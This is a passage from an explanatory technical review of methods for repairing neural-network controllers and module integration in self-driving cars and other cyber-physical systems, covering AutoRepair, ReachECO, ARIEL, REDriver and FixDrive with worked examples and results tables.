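The search supplies the missing labels. Nobody knew in advance what acceleration the car should have chosen at second 2, but a patch that keeps the gap above 5 gives an acceptable value.

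A patch consists of a start time, an end time and four command values joined by straight lines. The genetic algorithm NSGA-II starts with 40 candidate patches and improves them over 10 generations, scoring them by simulating the system. It favors patches that score well, are short and stay close to the original commands. Small changes are less likely to harm other aspects of performance, and they keep extreme commands out of the training data.

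These aims conflict, because braking earlier and harder leaves a larger gap but departs further from the original commands. The algorithm therefore returns a set of compromises, none of which is better than another in every respect. Lyu and colleagues tried three rules for choosing among the patches that meet the requirement. MinSat picks the patch with the lowest passing score, Similar picks the one that changes the commands least, and Random picks one at random.

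### Before and after repair

Lyu and colleagues tested AutoRepair on three models built in Simulink, a program engineers widely use to simulate machines. The first was the cruise control. The second was a fuel controller that must keep an engine's air-to-fuel ratio within 15% of its target for 30 seconds. The third was a water tank whose level must be within 0.86 of its target during three one-second periods. The team trained two controllers for each model, which gave six test systems. All the controllers were small, with three hidden layers of 5 to 30 neurons each.

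The repair used 10,000 runs of each system, and the testing used another 1,000. The table shows the share of test runs that met the requirement.

| System | Original | MinSat | Similar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
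| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

With the best rule for each system, safety improved by 0.4 to 14.2 percentage points. The largest improvement was in the first fuel controller, where unsafe runs fell from 146 to 4. But 6 of the 18 repairs made the system less safe. MinSat raised the number of unsafe runs in the first cruise-control system from 26 to 240, so at least 214 previously safe runs became unsafe.

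In all six systems, the rule that did best on the 10,000 repair runs also did best on the test runs. This suggests that the best results didn't depend on luck, even though no single rule worked everywhere. Engineers could therefore try all three rules, check the repaired controllers on the runs they already have, and keep the original controller if none helps.

Lyu and colleagues mention the quality of the retraining as one possible cause of the bad results. The results probably suffered in part because AutoRepair uses the requirement to correct the examples but not to train the network. Retraining only fits the network to the recorded command at each moment. Any small error in a command changes the next state the controller receives, so a controller can match most of its examples closely and still let the car get too near.

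The team also checked, for MinSat only, whether safer controllers performed worse in other ways. The second cruise control lost almost no speed or distance travelled, but the second fuel controller strayed further from its target ratio.

### Searching for weights with the system's own score

ContrRep, a later method by some of the same researchers, uses the system-level requirement to guide a search for new values of a controller's weights. As described in *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), it starts with the requirement, a set of tests that pass or fail it, and some suspect weights in the controller. ContrRep resembles Arachne, which searches for better weights in image classifiers, but it evaluates weights by the behaviour of the whole system instead of by image labels.

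Lyu and colleagues report that ContrRep effectively repairs the controllers of real-world systems. In slides about the work, they give a more realistic cruise-control requirement, which adds 1.4 times the car's own speed to the necessary gap, or 28 metres at 20 metres per second.

The programme of a 2026 software-testing conference includes two related projects. Lyu and others use neuron activity over time to find faults in AI-enabled machines, and *FlowRepair* applies search-based repair to controllers modelled in Simulink.

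### Learning from a safety controller

AutoRepair has to search for safe commands, whereas *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) gets them from a second controller. This safety controller uses a model of the car's motion to predict several steps ahead. If the network's next command would leave no safe way to continue, the safety controller replaces that command.

The network and safety controller together are already safer than the network alone, but frequent switching between them makes the car slower and its path less smooth. Zhou and colleagues therefore train the network on the safety controller's interventions, so that it seldom needs them. Their earlier work also repairs a network according to how the whole machine behaves, so AutoRepair was first only in a narrow sense. Lyu and colleagues point out that AutoRepair finds the corrections itself, without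 assuming a safe controller to learn from as Zhou's team does.

Zhou and colleagues compare two ways to use the safety controller's interventions. The simpler way is to run the network and the controller together, train the network on the resulting runs, and repeat until the controller no longer steps in. The network may then copy the controller's caution as well as its safe behavior. The other way adds a step that searches for safe runs as close as possible to what the original network would have done, and trains the network on those.

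Zhou and colleagues first tested the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added the rule that the car must not be going faster than 0.02 when it reaches the top. The original network reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but broke this rule. The simple repair took 89.3 steps, while the repair that stayed close to the original took 84.9 and needed no interventions.

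The second test put a patch of ice on a roundabout in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car that slid out of its lane had to return within five seconds. With the original network, the car failed to return. Adding the safety controller brought it back but slowed it to 1.2 metres per second at one point. The simple repair slowed it to 2.4 metres per second, and the closer repair to 5.2.

When the researchers removed the ice, the network from the simple repair steered inwards anyway and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, while the other network stayed in its lane. The test covers only one roundabout and one patch of ice, but it shows how a repair for a rare event can make ordinary driving worse. Further research on this problem includes *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2024).

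The experiment also gives a practical reason to repair the network instead of relying on the safety controller. The safety controller took an average of 0.39 seconds to compute a command, while the network took 0.0003 seconds. The simulated car needed a command every 0.03 seconds, so the safety controller was 13 times too slow for a real car of this kind.

### Proving that the repaired controller is safe

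Formal guarantees are possible for controllers as well as for image classifiers. The method in *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2021) calculates every output that a network can produce from a given range of inputs. If some of these outputs are unsafe, it traces them back to the exact regions of input that cause them, adds examples from those regions to the training data and retrains the network. It repeats this until it can prove that no unsafe output remains and the network still performs well enough.

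Yang and colleagues repaired all their test networks, which included controllers for aircraft collision avoidance and for a rocket lander, with negligible loss of performance. The method takes a lot of computation, because in the worst case the number of regions doubles with every neuron. A more serious limitation here is that the requirement covers only the network's own inputs and outputs. It can forbid certain commands in certain states, but only if someone already knows which commands are dangerous.

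That is difficult because a dangerous command may come long before the accident. Suppose a car is closing on a slower vehicle at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to avoid a collision. If the gap is already down to 30 metres, no command can prevent the collision, so a repair must change what the controller did earlier.

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) extend proof-based repair to this situation in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and give one command for each cell. It calculates step by step which states the machine could reach from all the permitted initial states, overestimating when it can't be exact. If these include an unsafe state, ReachECO looks for a different command at that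 step. If no command helps, it goes back one step at a time until it finds a command that avoids the unsafe state.

Repairs for different failures may require different commands in the same cell. A solver therefore searches for one set of commands that satisfies every repair while staying close to the original controller. ReachECO then changes only the cells that need it.

Kresse and colleagues used ReachECO to repair five cruise controllers and prove that none of them would ever hit a car ahead moving at constant speed. The repairs took about 19 seconds on average when ReachECO was given only the definition of a collision, and about 2 seconds when it was also given the states from which a collision was unavoidable. With that extra information, it changed about 8% of the controller's responses. Ordinary retraining of the same type of controller also led to a proof, but changed about 97% of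 them. Performance also improved, with the average reward used in training the controllers rising from 2,434 to 3,861.

In another test, a simulated car had completed 1,000 runs without a violation, yet ReachECO could not prove its controller safe. Changing 39 cells made the proof possible. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether those cells contained a rare failure that the runs had missed or whether the overestimate had caused a false alarm. The runs don't rule out a rare failure, since a controller that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 runs without failing.

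These proofs currently work only for machines that a few numbers can describe, and Kresse and colleagues call larger systems the most important remaining challenge. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) takes a different approach to proof. Its method monitors a neural controller and a certificate, a second function meant to show that the controller is correct, and uses the observations to repair both.

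### When the controller is not to blame

Lyu and colleagues explicitly assume that the controller's decisions caused the unsafe behaviour. This is almost true by design in their experiments, because each system contains only a machine and a controller. The controller receives the machine's state directly, so there is no detector that could give it wrong information.

Shaw and colleagues describe four main modules in a self-driving car. Perception combines the sensor data, localisation works out where the car is, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and speed. Control comes last, so errors in the other three modules carry through to it.

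Suppose the perception module always reports the gap as 5 metres larger than it is. The simulator records the true gap, so AutoRepair would detect the violations and find patches that brake earlier. Retraining could then make the controller compensate for the error, and the car would meet its requirement. But the perception module would still be wrong, and any other module that used the reported gap would receive the wrong number. If someone later corrected the perception module, the controller would brake too early.

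Retraining the controller cannot compensate if the perception module sometimes misses the car ahead completely, because the controller then receives the same input as on an empty road. Suppose 99 of every 100 training examples with this input come from empty roads and contain no braking, and one comes from a corrected run and contains braking at 5 metres per second squared. A network trained to minimise the squared error will learn to brake at the average, 0.05 metres per second squared. This is far too weak to prevent a collision, and it also slows the car slightly on empty roads. AutoRepair can correct the recorded run because a patch can apply the brakes at a particular time, but the controller's input does not indicate when to brake.

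A proof like ReachECO's has the same gap. It treats the controller's command as a function of the machine's true state, so it does not cover a car whose perception module reports the wrong state.

Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, test the assumption that a suspected module caused the system's failure. They treat the module as a table of inputs and outputs, and search for a minimal set of outputs that, if changed, would have prevented the failure. If the search succeeds, the changed table is the repair. If it fails, they conclude with high statistical confidence that the module did not cause the failure.

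This test can rule out a controller that could not have prevented the failure, but it is less useful for deciding which of several modules to repair. If the perception module always overestimates the gap, earlier braking would still have prevented the collision, so the test would identify the controller as the cause even though its input was wrong.

Repairing the perception module against the same requirement could also go wrong. A search that optimized only for the gap might produce a detector that makes the controller brake in time by reporting a car that isn't there. The repaired system would meet its requirement because its detector had become less accurate. Engineers would need a second requirement on the detector, which they could at least check in simulation, where every object's position is known.

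### What it costs to need a simulator

All these methods need a model of the machine and its surroundings, but they differ in what kind of model they need. Zhou and colleagues needed only a rough approximation of the car's motion. AutoRepair needs a simulator it can run repeatedly, but not the simulator's equations. ReachECO needs a calculation that includes every state the real machine could reach. The causal test by Lu and colleagues requires an exact model with no randomness, and they tried it only on the mountain car.

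AutoRepair depends on replaying a failed run with different commands, which nobody can do on a real road. Its cruise-control simulation also presets the acceleration of the car ahead. That is reasonable for a car in front, but at a busy junction other drivers would respond to the repaired car, so the rest of the recording would no longer apply.

Repair took a lot of computing time even for these small models. One simulated run took between 1 and 2.5 seconds, while repairing one failed run took between 3 and 11 minutes on average, or roughly 160 to 280 times as long. Repairing the second cruise-control system's 1,800 failed runs took about 280 hours of computing. The whole evaluation took about 480 hours on 20 rented cloud machines. If each run took a minute, as it might in a detailed driving simulator, repairing those 1,800 failures at the same ratio would take one machine about eleven months.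 Engineers could shorten this by splitting the work across many machines or repairing only a sample of the failures.

Realism is a harder problem, especially for networks that process images. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* notes that simulators are always imperfect, which affects the validity of test results. The method looks for failures in simulated scenes and uses a generative network to improve the simulations, then retrains a network that labels the parts of an image. AutoRepair's controllers avoid this problem because they receive a few numbers, such as speed and distance, instead of images.

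## The case for correcting how modules are combined and run

The methods that judge a repair by the whole system's behaviour still change a single network. This is the wrong fix when every module works correctly and the system fails because of how it combines their outputs. Some researchers therefore leave the networks unchanged and repair the rules that combine the outputs, or add a layer that corrects the system's behaviour while it runs.

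Software engineers call a unit of functionality a feature. Khoshmanesh, Yavuz and Lutz (2021), in *Learning Feature Interactions With and Without Specifications*, define a feature interaction as interference between two features that each behave as intended alone but produce different, unintended behaviour together. One of their examples is an email program that can encrypt and forward messages. If Anna sends Ben an encrypted message and Ben forwards it to Carla without having Carla's key, the program exposes the message by sending it as plain text, even though encryption and forwarding each work on their own.

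### When cruise control and pedestrian protection disagree

*Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving system with four features. Cruise control follows the car ahead at a safe distance. Traffic sign recognition slows or stops the car where a sign requires it. Pedestrian protection brakes for people, and emergency braking brakes more gently for other objects. All four can send commands at the same time, so engineers write integration rules that determine which feature controls the car at each moment.

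A simplified version has five rules. The system checks them in order and applies the first one whose conditions hold:

1. If a collision is close, the object is a pedestrian and the pedestrian is within a set distance, pedestrian protection takes control.
2. If a collision is close and the object is not a pedestrian, emergency braking takes control.
3. If the car is slower than the one ahead, cruise control takes control.
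4. If the car is above the speed limit and near the sign, traffic sign recognition takes control.
5. If there is a stop sign, traffic sign recognition takes control.

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second and the car ahead is pulling away at 20. A pedestrian steps into the gap, 30 metres in front. Cruise control outputs a command to accelerate, and pedestrian protection outputs a command to brake. Suppose also that rule 1 applies only when a collision is less than 3 seconds away and the pedestrian is less than 10 metres away. The collision is 2 seconds away, but the pedestrian is too far away for rule 1. Rule 2 excludes pedestrians, so rule 3 applies and the car accelerates. Rule 1 takes effect at 10 metres, which is too late, because even at its original speed a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 15² / (2 × 8) = 14 metres to stop.

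In this invented case, the detector found the pedestrian, pedestrian protection sent a braking request in time, and cruise control followed the car ahead as intended. Training the detector better would not prevent the collision, but raising the distance in rule 1 from 10 metres to 40 would.

Such failures also occur in industrial designs. The 2018 paper *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* reports a search for them in two versions of an industrial self-driving system. Experts judged the failures it found to be real faults, which nobody had identified by analysing the features and their requirements.

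### Repairing the integration rules

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues built a tool called ARIEL to repair such rules automatically and tried it on two systems from an industrial partner. Each system has the four features described above and 204 integration rules, but the order and thresholds of the rules differ between the two. The perception software includes a support vector machine, a simpler kind of machine-learning classifier than a deep neural network.

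The repair starts with a set of simulated drives, some of which break a safety requirement. Engineers can check whether the rules are at fault by running each feature alone, without the rules, in the same scenario. If the failure disappears, the rules caused it.

ARIEL then ranks the conditions in the rules by how suspicious they are. The usual approach, a formula called Tarantula, gives a high rank to code that runs in many failing tests and few passing ones. That works poorly here because each test runs the rules 1,200 times, once per time step, so passing and failing tests use many of the same conditions. ARIEL changes the top of the formula:

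suspicion(s) = [Σ wₜ·cₜ(s) / Σ wₜ] / [passed(s)/P + failed(s)/F]

Here s is a condition, and the sums cover the failing tests t. The weight wₜ measures how badly test t broke its requirement, and cₜ(s) is 1 if the system was using s at the moment of failure and 0 otherwise. P and F are the total numbers of passing and failing tests, and passed(s) and failed(s) count those that used s at any time.

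Suppose four tests fail, with severities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For any condition that every test in the suite uses at some point, the formula's denominator is 1 + 1 = 2. Tarantula would give all such conditions the same score, 1/2. ARIEL gives a condition 0.4/2 = 0.2 if it is in use only at the worst failure, 0.1/2 = 0.05 if it is in use only at the mildest, and zero if it is in use at none of them. In the pedestrian example, the car is following rule 1 when it hits the pedestrian, so the faulty distance condition would rank high. A condition that caused harm earlier in the drive but was no longer in use when the failure occurred would score zero.

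The search for a repair works as follows:

1. Pick one of the best rule sets found so far, starting with the original.
2. Pick a condition at random, giving suspicious ones a higher chance.
3. Change a threshold, reverse a comparison, change an arithmetic operation or move a rule up or down the order. Sometimes make further changes at once.
4. Run all the tests. Keep the new rule set if no stored one is at least as good on every safety requirement and better on one.
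5. Stop when a rule set passes every test, then undo any change that it doesn't need.

ARIEL stores partial repairs because the failures can have separate causes. One rule set may fix the pedestrian failure and another the speeding failure, and ARIEL can build on either. It tries only one new rule set at a time because running all the tests takes 20 minutes for one system and 30 for the other. A genetic algorithm with the usual population of 40 would need about 20 hours per generation.

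In one failure, a car following a faster one ignored a 50 km/h sign because the cruise-control rule came before the speed-limit rule. ARIEL swapped the two rules and made the speed-limit rule take effect further from the sign, so the car had time to slow down.

ARIEL repaired all the failures in both systems in each of 20 attempts, taking an average of five hours for the first system and 11 for the second. Each run of the tests took 20 minutes for the first system and 30 for the second, so ARIEL had time to try only about 15 and 22 candidate rule sets, respectively. A random search that could make several changes at once completely repaired the first system in 12 of 20 attempts and the second in 5. A genetic algorithm and a random search limited to one change never completely repaired either system.

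The main weakness is the small number of tests. The first system had nine, four of which failed, and the second had seven, two of which failed. ARIEL used the same tests to guide the search and to judge the result, so its perfect record does not show how the repaired cars would behave in a new situation. The tests exercised every branch of the rules, but a rule can work in one scenario and fail in another with different speeds and distances.

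When the partner company's lead engineers were asked to fix the failures themselves, they almost always proposed a new rule for the particular case. They found ARIEL's patches understandable and preferred them, because a growing list of rules is hard to maintain and new rules can introduce new faults. They also said they could not have worked out the patches by hand. However, ARIEL never adds rules, so it cannot repair failures caused by a missing rule.

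### Relaxing both requirements

Integration rules select one feature and ignore the rest. That is reasonable when one feature clearly matters more, but sometimes both are important. *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, Shedden and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a drone carrying an organ to a hospital. Turbulence drains the battery, so a safety feature commands the drone to land while the delivery feature commands it to keep flying. If the landing feature always wins, the organ may arrive too late for the patient.

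The method searches for a compromise while the drone is flying. It might lower the battery level at which the drone must land from 10% to 5%. Or it might slow the drone to save power, so that this limit has to fall only to 8%.

The method measures each compromise with the same temporal-logic score that AutoRepair uses for a whole run. Suppose a drone must stay above 5 metres for two seconds, and its heights at seconds 0, 1 and 2 are 6, 3 and 5.5 metres. Its score is its worst margin, 3 − 5 = −2, so it breaks the requirement. If engineers accept a minimum of 2 metres, the score becomes 3 − 2 = 1. The degree of weakening is the difference between the two scores, 1 − (−2) = 3.

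Engineers set in advance how far each requirement may be weakened. When two features conflict, a solver chooses the drone's next actions and the weakened requirements together, keeping the total weakening as small as possible. It uses a model of the drone and its surroundings to predict whether the actions will meet the weakened requirements. If the solver finds no answer within the limits, the drone follows only one of the features.

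Chu and colleagues tested this in a drone simulator on two conflicts: the organ delivery, and a case where a drone had to stay inside a boundary while escaping from a second drone. They ran 25 random scenarios for each conflict and scored each approach by averaging how well the drone met the two original requirements. The compromises scored higher than fixed priorities in both conflicts.

That average favours compromise, since partly meeting two requirements can score better than fully meeting one. Fixed priorities still gave the best result for whichever feature they put first. In the organ delivery, the average was negative for both methods because a drone can't land and keep flying at once. A compromise may also be unacceptable when one requirement protects human life, and engineers would then have to forbid any weakening of that requirement.

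### Correcting a plan before the car follows it

The drone method settles each conflict as it arises, without permanently changing either feature. Run-time enforcement applies the same idea to any rule, using a guard that checks each planned action and changes it if it would break the rule. Rejecting a network's most uncertain predictions also works from outside the network, but unlike a guard, it doesn't supply a replacement.

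Earlier guards for self-driving cars often intervened bluntly, such as by applying the emergency brake when a collision was likely. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024) designed *REDriver* to make smaller corrections and enforce a wider range of rules, including Chinese traffic law. They added it to Baidu's Apollo without changing Apollo's own modules. Apollo's planner produces a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, and REDriver intercepts it before it reaches the control module.

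REDriver combines the planned trajectory with Apollo's predictions about traffic lights and other road users, and uses temporal logic to score how close the car will come to breaking a law. If the score is below a threshold θ, REDriver finds the first moment when this happens. It then uses the gradient to find whether the car's planned speed, position or direction affects the score most, and changes that one.

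Sun and colleagues consider a car approaching a traffic light that is about to turn red. Their version of the law applies to cars within 2 metres of the stop line, so the score before the line is the remaining distance minus 2.

| Time from now (seconds) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned distance to the stop line (metres) | 44 | 30.66 | 19.17 | 8.15 | −0.75 |
| Score up to that time | 42 | 28.66 | 17.17 | 6.15 | 0 |

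The plan would take the car over the stop line on red at second 8. The score first falls below the threshold θ = 10 at second 6, when it is 6.15. The gradient is 0.5 for both the distance to the stop line and the distance to the junction, which are equal here. REDriver divides the shortfall by the gradient, (10 − 6.15) / 0.5 = 7.7, and moves the planned position at second 6 back by 7.7 metres. This lengthens both distances, so the score rises to 13.85. If this change lowers the score instead, REDriver halves the change until the score improves.

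The correction moves a single point and ignores how position, speed and acceleration depend on one another, because modelling those dependencies would essentially mean rebuilding the planner. But Apollo updates its trajectory continually, so the corrections don't accumulate.

Sun and colleagues tested REDriver in three simulated junction scenarios chosen because Apollo often broke the traffic-light law in them. The table shows how many of 100 runs obeyed the law.

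| Junction | Apollo alone | REDriver, θ = 0 | REDriver, best θ | REDriver, θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 39 |

At the first two junctions, Apollo often failed by being too cautious, stopping at a green light when it had room to pass. REDriver made the car proceed, which also cut the average journey time at the double-lined junction from 71 seconds to 45. The gain at the T-junction is much weaker evidence because it is the best result from 13 thresholds, and a difference of ten in 100 runs could easily be chance. Apollo's own stop command, which overrides the planned trajectory, also blocked some of REDriver's corrections there.

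If its threshold θ is too high, REDriver interferes with good plans, because many lawful trajectories have a score of 1. At the T-junction, it altered about 8% of plans with θ = 0.9 and 52% with θ = 1. REDriver can therefore cause failures itself, and engineers have to tune it as carefully as the modules it corrects.

Each check took about 2 milliseconds on average, or roughly 5% of the time Apollo needed to produce a plan, so speed was not a problem. However, REDriver could enforce only 7 of the 14 legal provisions that Sun and colleagues list. They attribute the failures on the other 7 to the simulator, which had no working fog lights, for example.

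REDriver also assumes that the sensor data is accurate. If the perception module misses a pedestrian, the predicted surroundings contain no pedestrian, and a plan to drive straight on gets a good score.

### Driving rules written by a language model

Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *FIXDRIVE*, argue that run-time enforcement should be a last resort because its corrections apply only to the immediate situation and are hard for people to interpret. Their tool, FixDrive, instead analyses a drive after it has failed and writes a general rule to prevent similar failures.

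FixDrive first uses the temporal-logic score to find two moments in the recording. The violation is the first moment when the score reaches zero or less, and the near miss is the first moment when it falls to a chosen threshold δ. For example, if the speed limit is 60 km/h and a car starts from rest and gains 1 km/h at each time step, the violation comes at step 60. With δ = 5, the near miss comes at step 55.

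FixDrive then gives a picture of each moment to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that can also interpret images. The pictures come from Apollo's display and show the car, the objects around it and their predicted paths. The accompanying text tells the model to imagine being a driver. It also describes the weather, explains the colours in the pictures, states the broken rule and lists Apollo's current settings.

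The language model writes its rules in μDrive, a small language for driving rules. Each rule has a trigger event, optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional end event. For example, one rule starts when the car enters a junction. If the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres, the rule sets the cruising speed to 30 km/h until the car leaves the junction. A template ensures that each rule is valid but not that it is useful, so FixDrive tests each one in a simulator. The accepted rules then adjust the planner's settings while the car drives. The language model isn't used on the road because it would be too slow.

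Sun and colleagues tested FixDrive on eight scenarios in which Apollo regularly failed, and asked the model for 20 repairs in each. The table compares the share of runs that Apollo and REDriver passed with the share of FixDrive's repairs that worked.

| What Apollo did wrong | Apollo: runs passed | REDriver: runs passed | FixDrive: repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned on green without yielding, and crashed | 0% | 0% | 30% |
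| Turned left at a stop sign without yielding, and crashed | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Entered a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Entered a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stopped behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Drove too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Handled a traffic jam at a junction wrongly | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Got stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

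Sun and colleagues also report a 100% pass rate for FixDrive in every scenario, but they measured it only on repairs they had already selected because they worked. About half of the model's suggestions succeeded across the eight scenarios. Selecting repairs this way is legitimate, since engineers can test suggestions in a simulator and discard the bad ones, but it makes FixDrive dependent on a simulator that reproduces the failure.

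When the researchers described the two moments only in words, without pictures, the average success rate fell from 51% to 18%. The choice of near miss also mattered. They tried seven values of δ, and only δ = 15 led to a working repair in all eight scenarios. They had chosen that value using the same scenarios, so a new kind of failure might need a different one.

Each suggestion cost just under $0.08, and analysing a recording took between 3 and 12 minutes. At a success rate of 15%, engineers would need about seven attempts per violation on average, which would cost roughly $0.50 plus the computing time for the simulated tests. That is still very cheap compared with an engineer's time.

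The researchers also checked for side effects by applying FixDrive's 22 rule programs to 269 standard Apollo scenarios. Apollo alone completed 244 scenarios and had 9 accidents. With the new rules, it had 8 accidents and completed 253 scenarios, including all 244 from before. This is a better record on regressions than most of the single-network repairs that You and colleagues compared, but the results aren't directly comparable because completing a journey is a much coarser test than classifying thousands of images.

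### Several models for one task

Redundancy, another way to change how modules work together, means having several models do the same task and combining their answers. If one fails, the others may outvote it. This helps less when the models tend to fail on the same inputs.

Suppose three networks each misclassify 10% of images, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong when exactly two networks are wrong in the same way or when all three are. For a yes-or-no question, where there is only one way to be wrong, the probability is:

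3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that half of each network's errors come from heavy fog, which defeats all three at once. In 5% of images, all three are wrong. In the remaining 95%, each is wrong independently with probability 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. The vote's error rate is then:

0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

Each network is as accurate as before, but the vote now fails twice as often. Adding more networks of the same kind would never bring the error below 5%. If a disturbance makes each network wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error to about 65%, even when the errors are independent.

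The steering system Rambo, for example, averages the predictions of three networks. The worst of the three had an error of 0.065 on clean images. If their errors had been independent random noise, the average should have had an error of at most 0.065/√3, or about 0.038. The measured error was 0.045, so the networks seem to have shared some of their errors even on clean images. Under strong motion blur, which badly affected two of the networks, taking the middle prediction instead of the average would have helped only when those two erred in opposite directions.

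Using different sensors is a common way to make errors less alike. Darkness, for example, affects a camera much more than a laser scanner. In 2023, Xinyu Gao, Zhijie Wang and others published a benchmark for AI systems that fuse data from several sensors. It covers object detection, object tracking and depth completion (filling the gaps in a laser scanner's distance measurements). They tested fused systems under 14 kinds of disturbance and found that they were still fragile.

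That result fits the arithmetic, since bad weather can disturb a camera and a laser scanner at the same time. Fusion also creates weaknesses that voting doesn't have. A fusion network needs the two sensors to agree on where things are, so a small misalignment can spoil its output even if each sensor is working. Training it with both sensors always present doesn't prepare it to work with only one. Adding a sensor is therefore not enough to repair a system, and engineers also have to test what the system does when that sensor fails.

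### Where developers make their changes

Developers of real driving software have fixed the way modules fit together. In 2025, Yuntianyi Chen, Yuqi Huai and others published a study that found such repairs among 1,331 bug fixes in Apollo and Autoware, the two main open-source driving systems. Common kinds of fix included changes to path planning, data flow and configuration (settings such as thresholds and file locations).

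This supports the view that many repairs belong outside the networks, but it doesn't show that most failures originate there. The study draws on the projects' code and bug reports. A developer who retrains a detector may only replace a file of weights, which is much harder to recognise as a bug fix than a changed line of code. A count of fixes also treats a wrong file location the same as a fault that could cause a crash.

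### Faults that a guard hides

The main objection to correcting a system from outside is that a guard can hide a fault without removing it. When REDriver moves a planned position back by 7.7 metres because the trajectory crossed the stop line on red, the planner itself does not change. It will make the same mistake at the next red light, and the car is safe only while the guard works and covers the situation. Engineers may also see fewer failures and conclude that the planner has improved. If they later change the planner or remove the guard, the fault can reappear.

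Defenders of this approach can reply that the objection doesn't apply to every correction outside a network. In the pedestrian example, the fault is the 10-metre limit in rule 1, so changing the limit removes the fault. Shaw and colleagues likewise count both patching faults and reconfiguring a driving system's behaviour as repair.

One argument for guards is that hiding a fault is often better than leaving people exposed to it. Retraining a network takes time and can cause regressions, whereas engineers can deploy a guard as soon as they have tested it. This speed matters if the fault would otherwise lead to a vehicle recall. A guard that records its interventions can also help engineers find the hidden fault, because each intervention marks a plan that might have broken a rule. Zhou and colleagues used such records to retrain a controller until it seldom needed correcting.

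This reply is weaker when the guard depends on the same information as the module it corrects. In the FixDrive experiments, REDriver prevented none of the crashes in which Apollo failed to yield. In the crash on a green light, Apollo had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would not be in its way, and REDriver relied on the same prediction. REDriver could not reverse Apollo's decision to go first, and its record of interventions would not have shown engineers that the prediction was wrong.

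## The case for repairing all modules together

Because modules can depend on one another, some researchers conclude that developers should change dependent modules together and judge the result by what the whole system does. For example, a guard that relies on a module's wrong prediction can't correct it, and a controller that has learned to compensate for a faulty detector brakes wrongly once someone repairs the detector.

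Suppose a question-answering system has two modules. The first takes notes from documents, and the second uses the notes to write an answer. The table shows invented figures for the share of questions the system answers correctly.

| | Answer module expects sentences | Answer module expects tables |
|---|---|---|
| Notes in sentences | 70% | 40% |
| Notes in tables | 40% | 90% |

A developer who starts with sentences, changes one module at a time and keeps only improvements will stay at 70%, because either change alone lowers the score to 40%. The developer can reach 90% only by changing both modules at once.

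One way to change modules together is to tune them all towards a single goal, whether or not anything has failed. Another is to start from a failure and edit whichever parts of the system need it. This second approach is most practical for systems built from language-model agents, because a program can rewrite the agents' prompts (instructions in ordinary language), their code and the connections between them.

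### Training modules through their connections

If every module is a neural network, developers can train them all with one loss. The chain rule gives the gradient for a weight in an earlier module. With two modules in sequence, for example, the gradient is the product of how much the weight affects the first module's output, how much that output affects the second module's output, and how much the second module's output affects the loss.

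A toy car shows how this works. Its detector reports the gap ahead as z = w·s, where s is a sensor reading and w is the detector's only weight. Its controller brakes at b = k·(20 − z), where k is the controller's only weight. The true gap is 10 metres, the sensor reads 10, and the right braking is 4 metres per second squared, which the car would produce with w = 1 and k = 0.4. But the detector has w = 1.5, so it reports 15 metres and the car brakes at only 2. With the loss J = (b − 4)², the gradients are:

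∂J/∂k = 2(b − 4) × (20 − z) = −4 × 5 = −20

∂J/∂w = 2(b − 4) × (−k) × s = −4 × (−0.4) × 10 = 16

Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, k rises from 0.4 to 0.6 and w falls from 1.5 to 1.34. The detector now outputs 13.4 metres and the car brakes at 0.6 × 6.6 = 3.96, which is almost exactly right.

Only the detector was wrong, but training changed both modules, so correcting the detector later would make the car brake at 6 instead of 4. Training on examples at other distances would solve the problem in this toy case, because only the original k and a correct w give the right braking at every distance. But real networks have so many weights that many wrong combinations can fit the training examples. Developers can reduce this risk by adding a separate loss for the detector's output, but they need labels for that output.

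Without the separate loss, the number that passes between the modules no longer has to represent the gap. End-to-end driving goes furthest, replacing the separate perception and planning modules with a single network that turns camera images into steering commands or a planned path. Each of the three networks in Rambo, the steering system from the 2022 corruption experiments, works this way.

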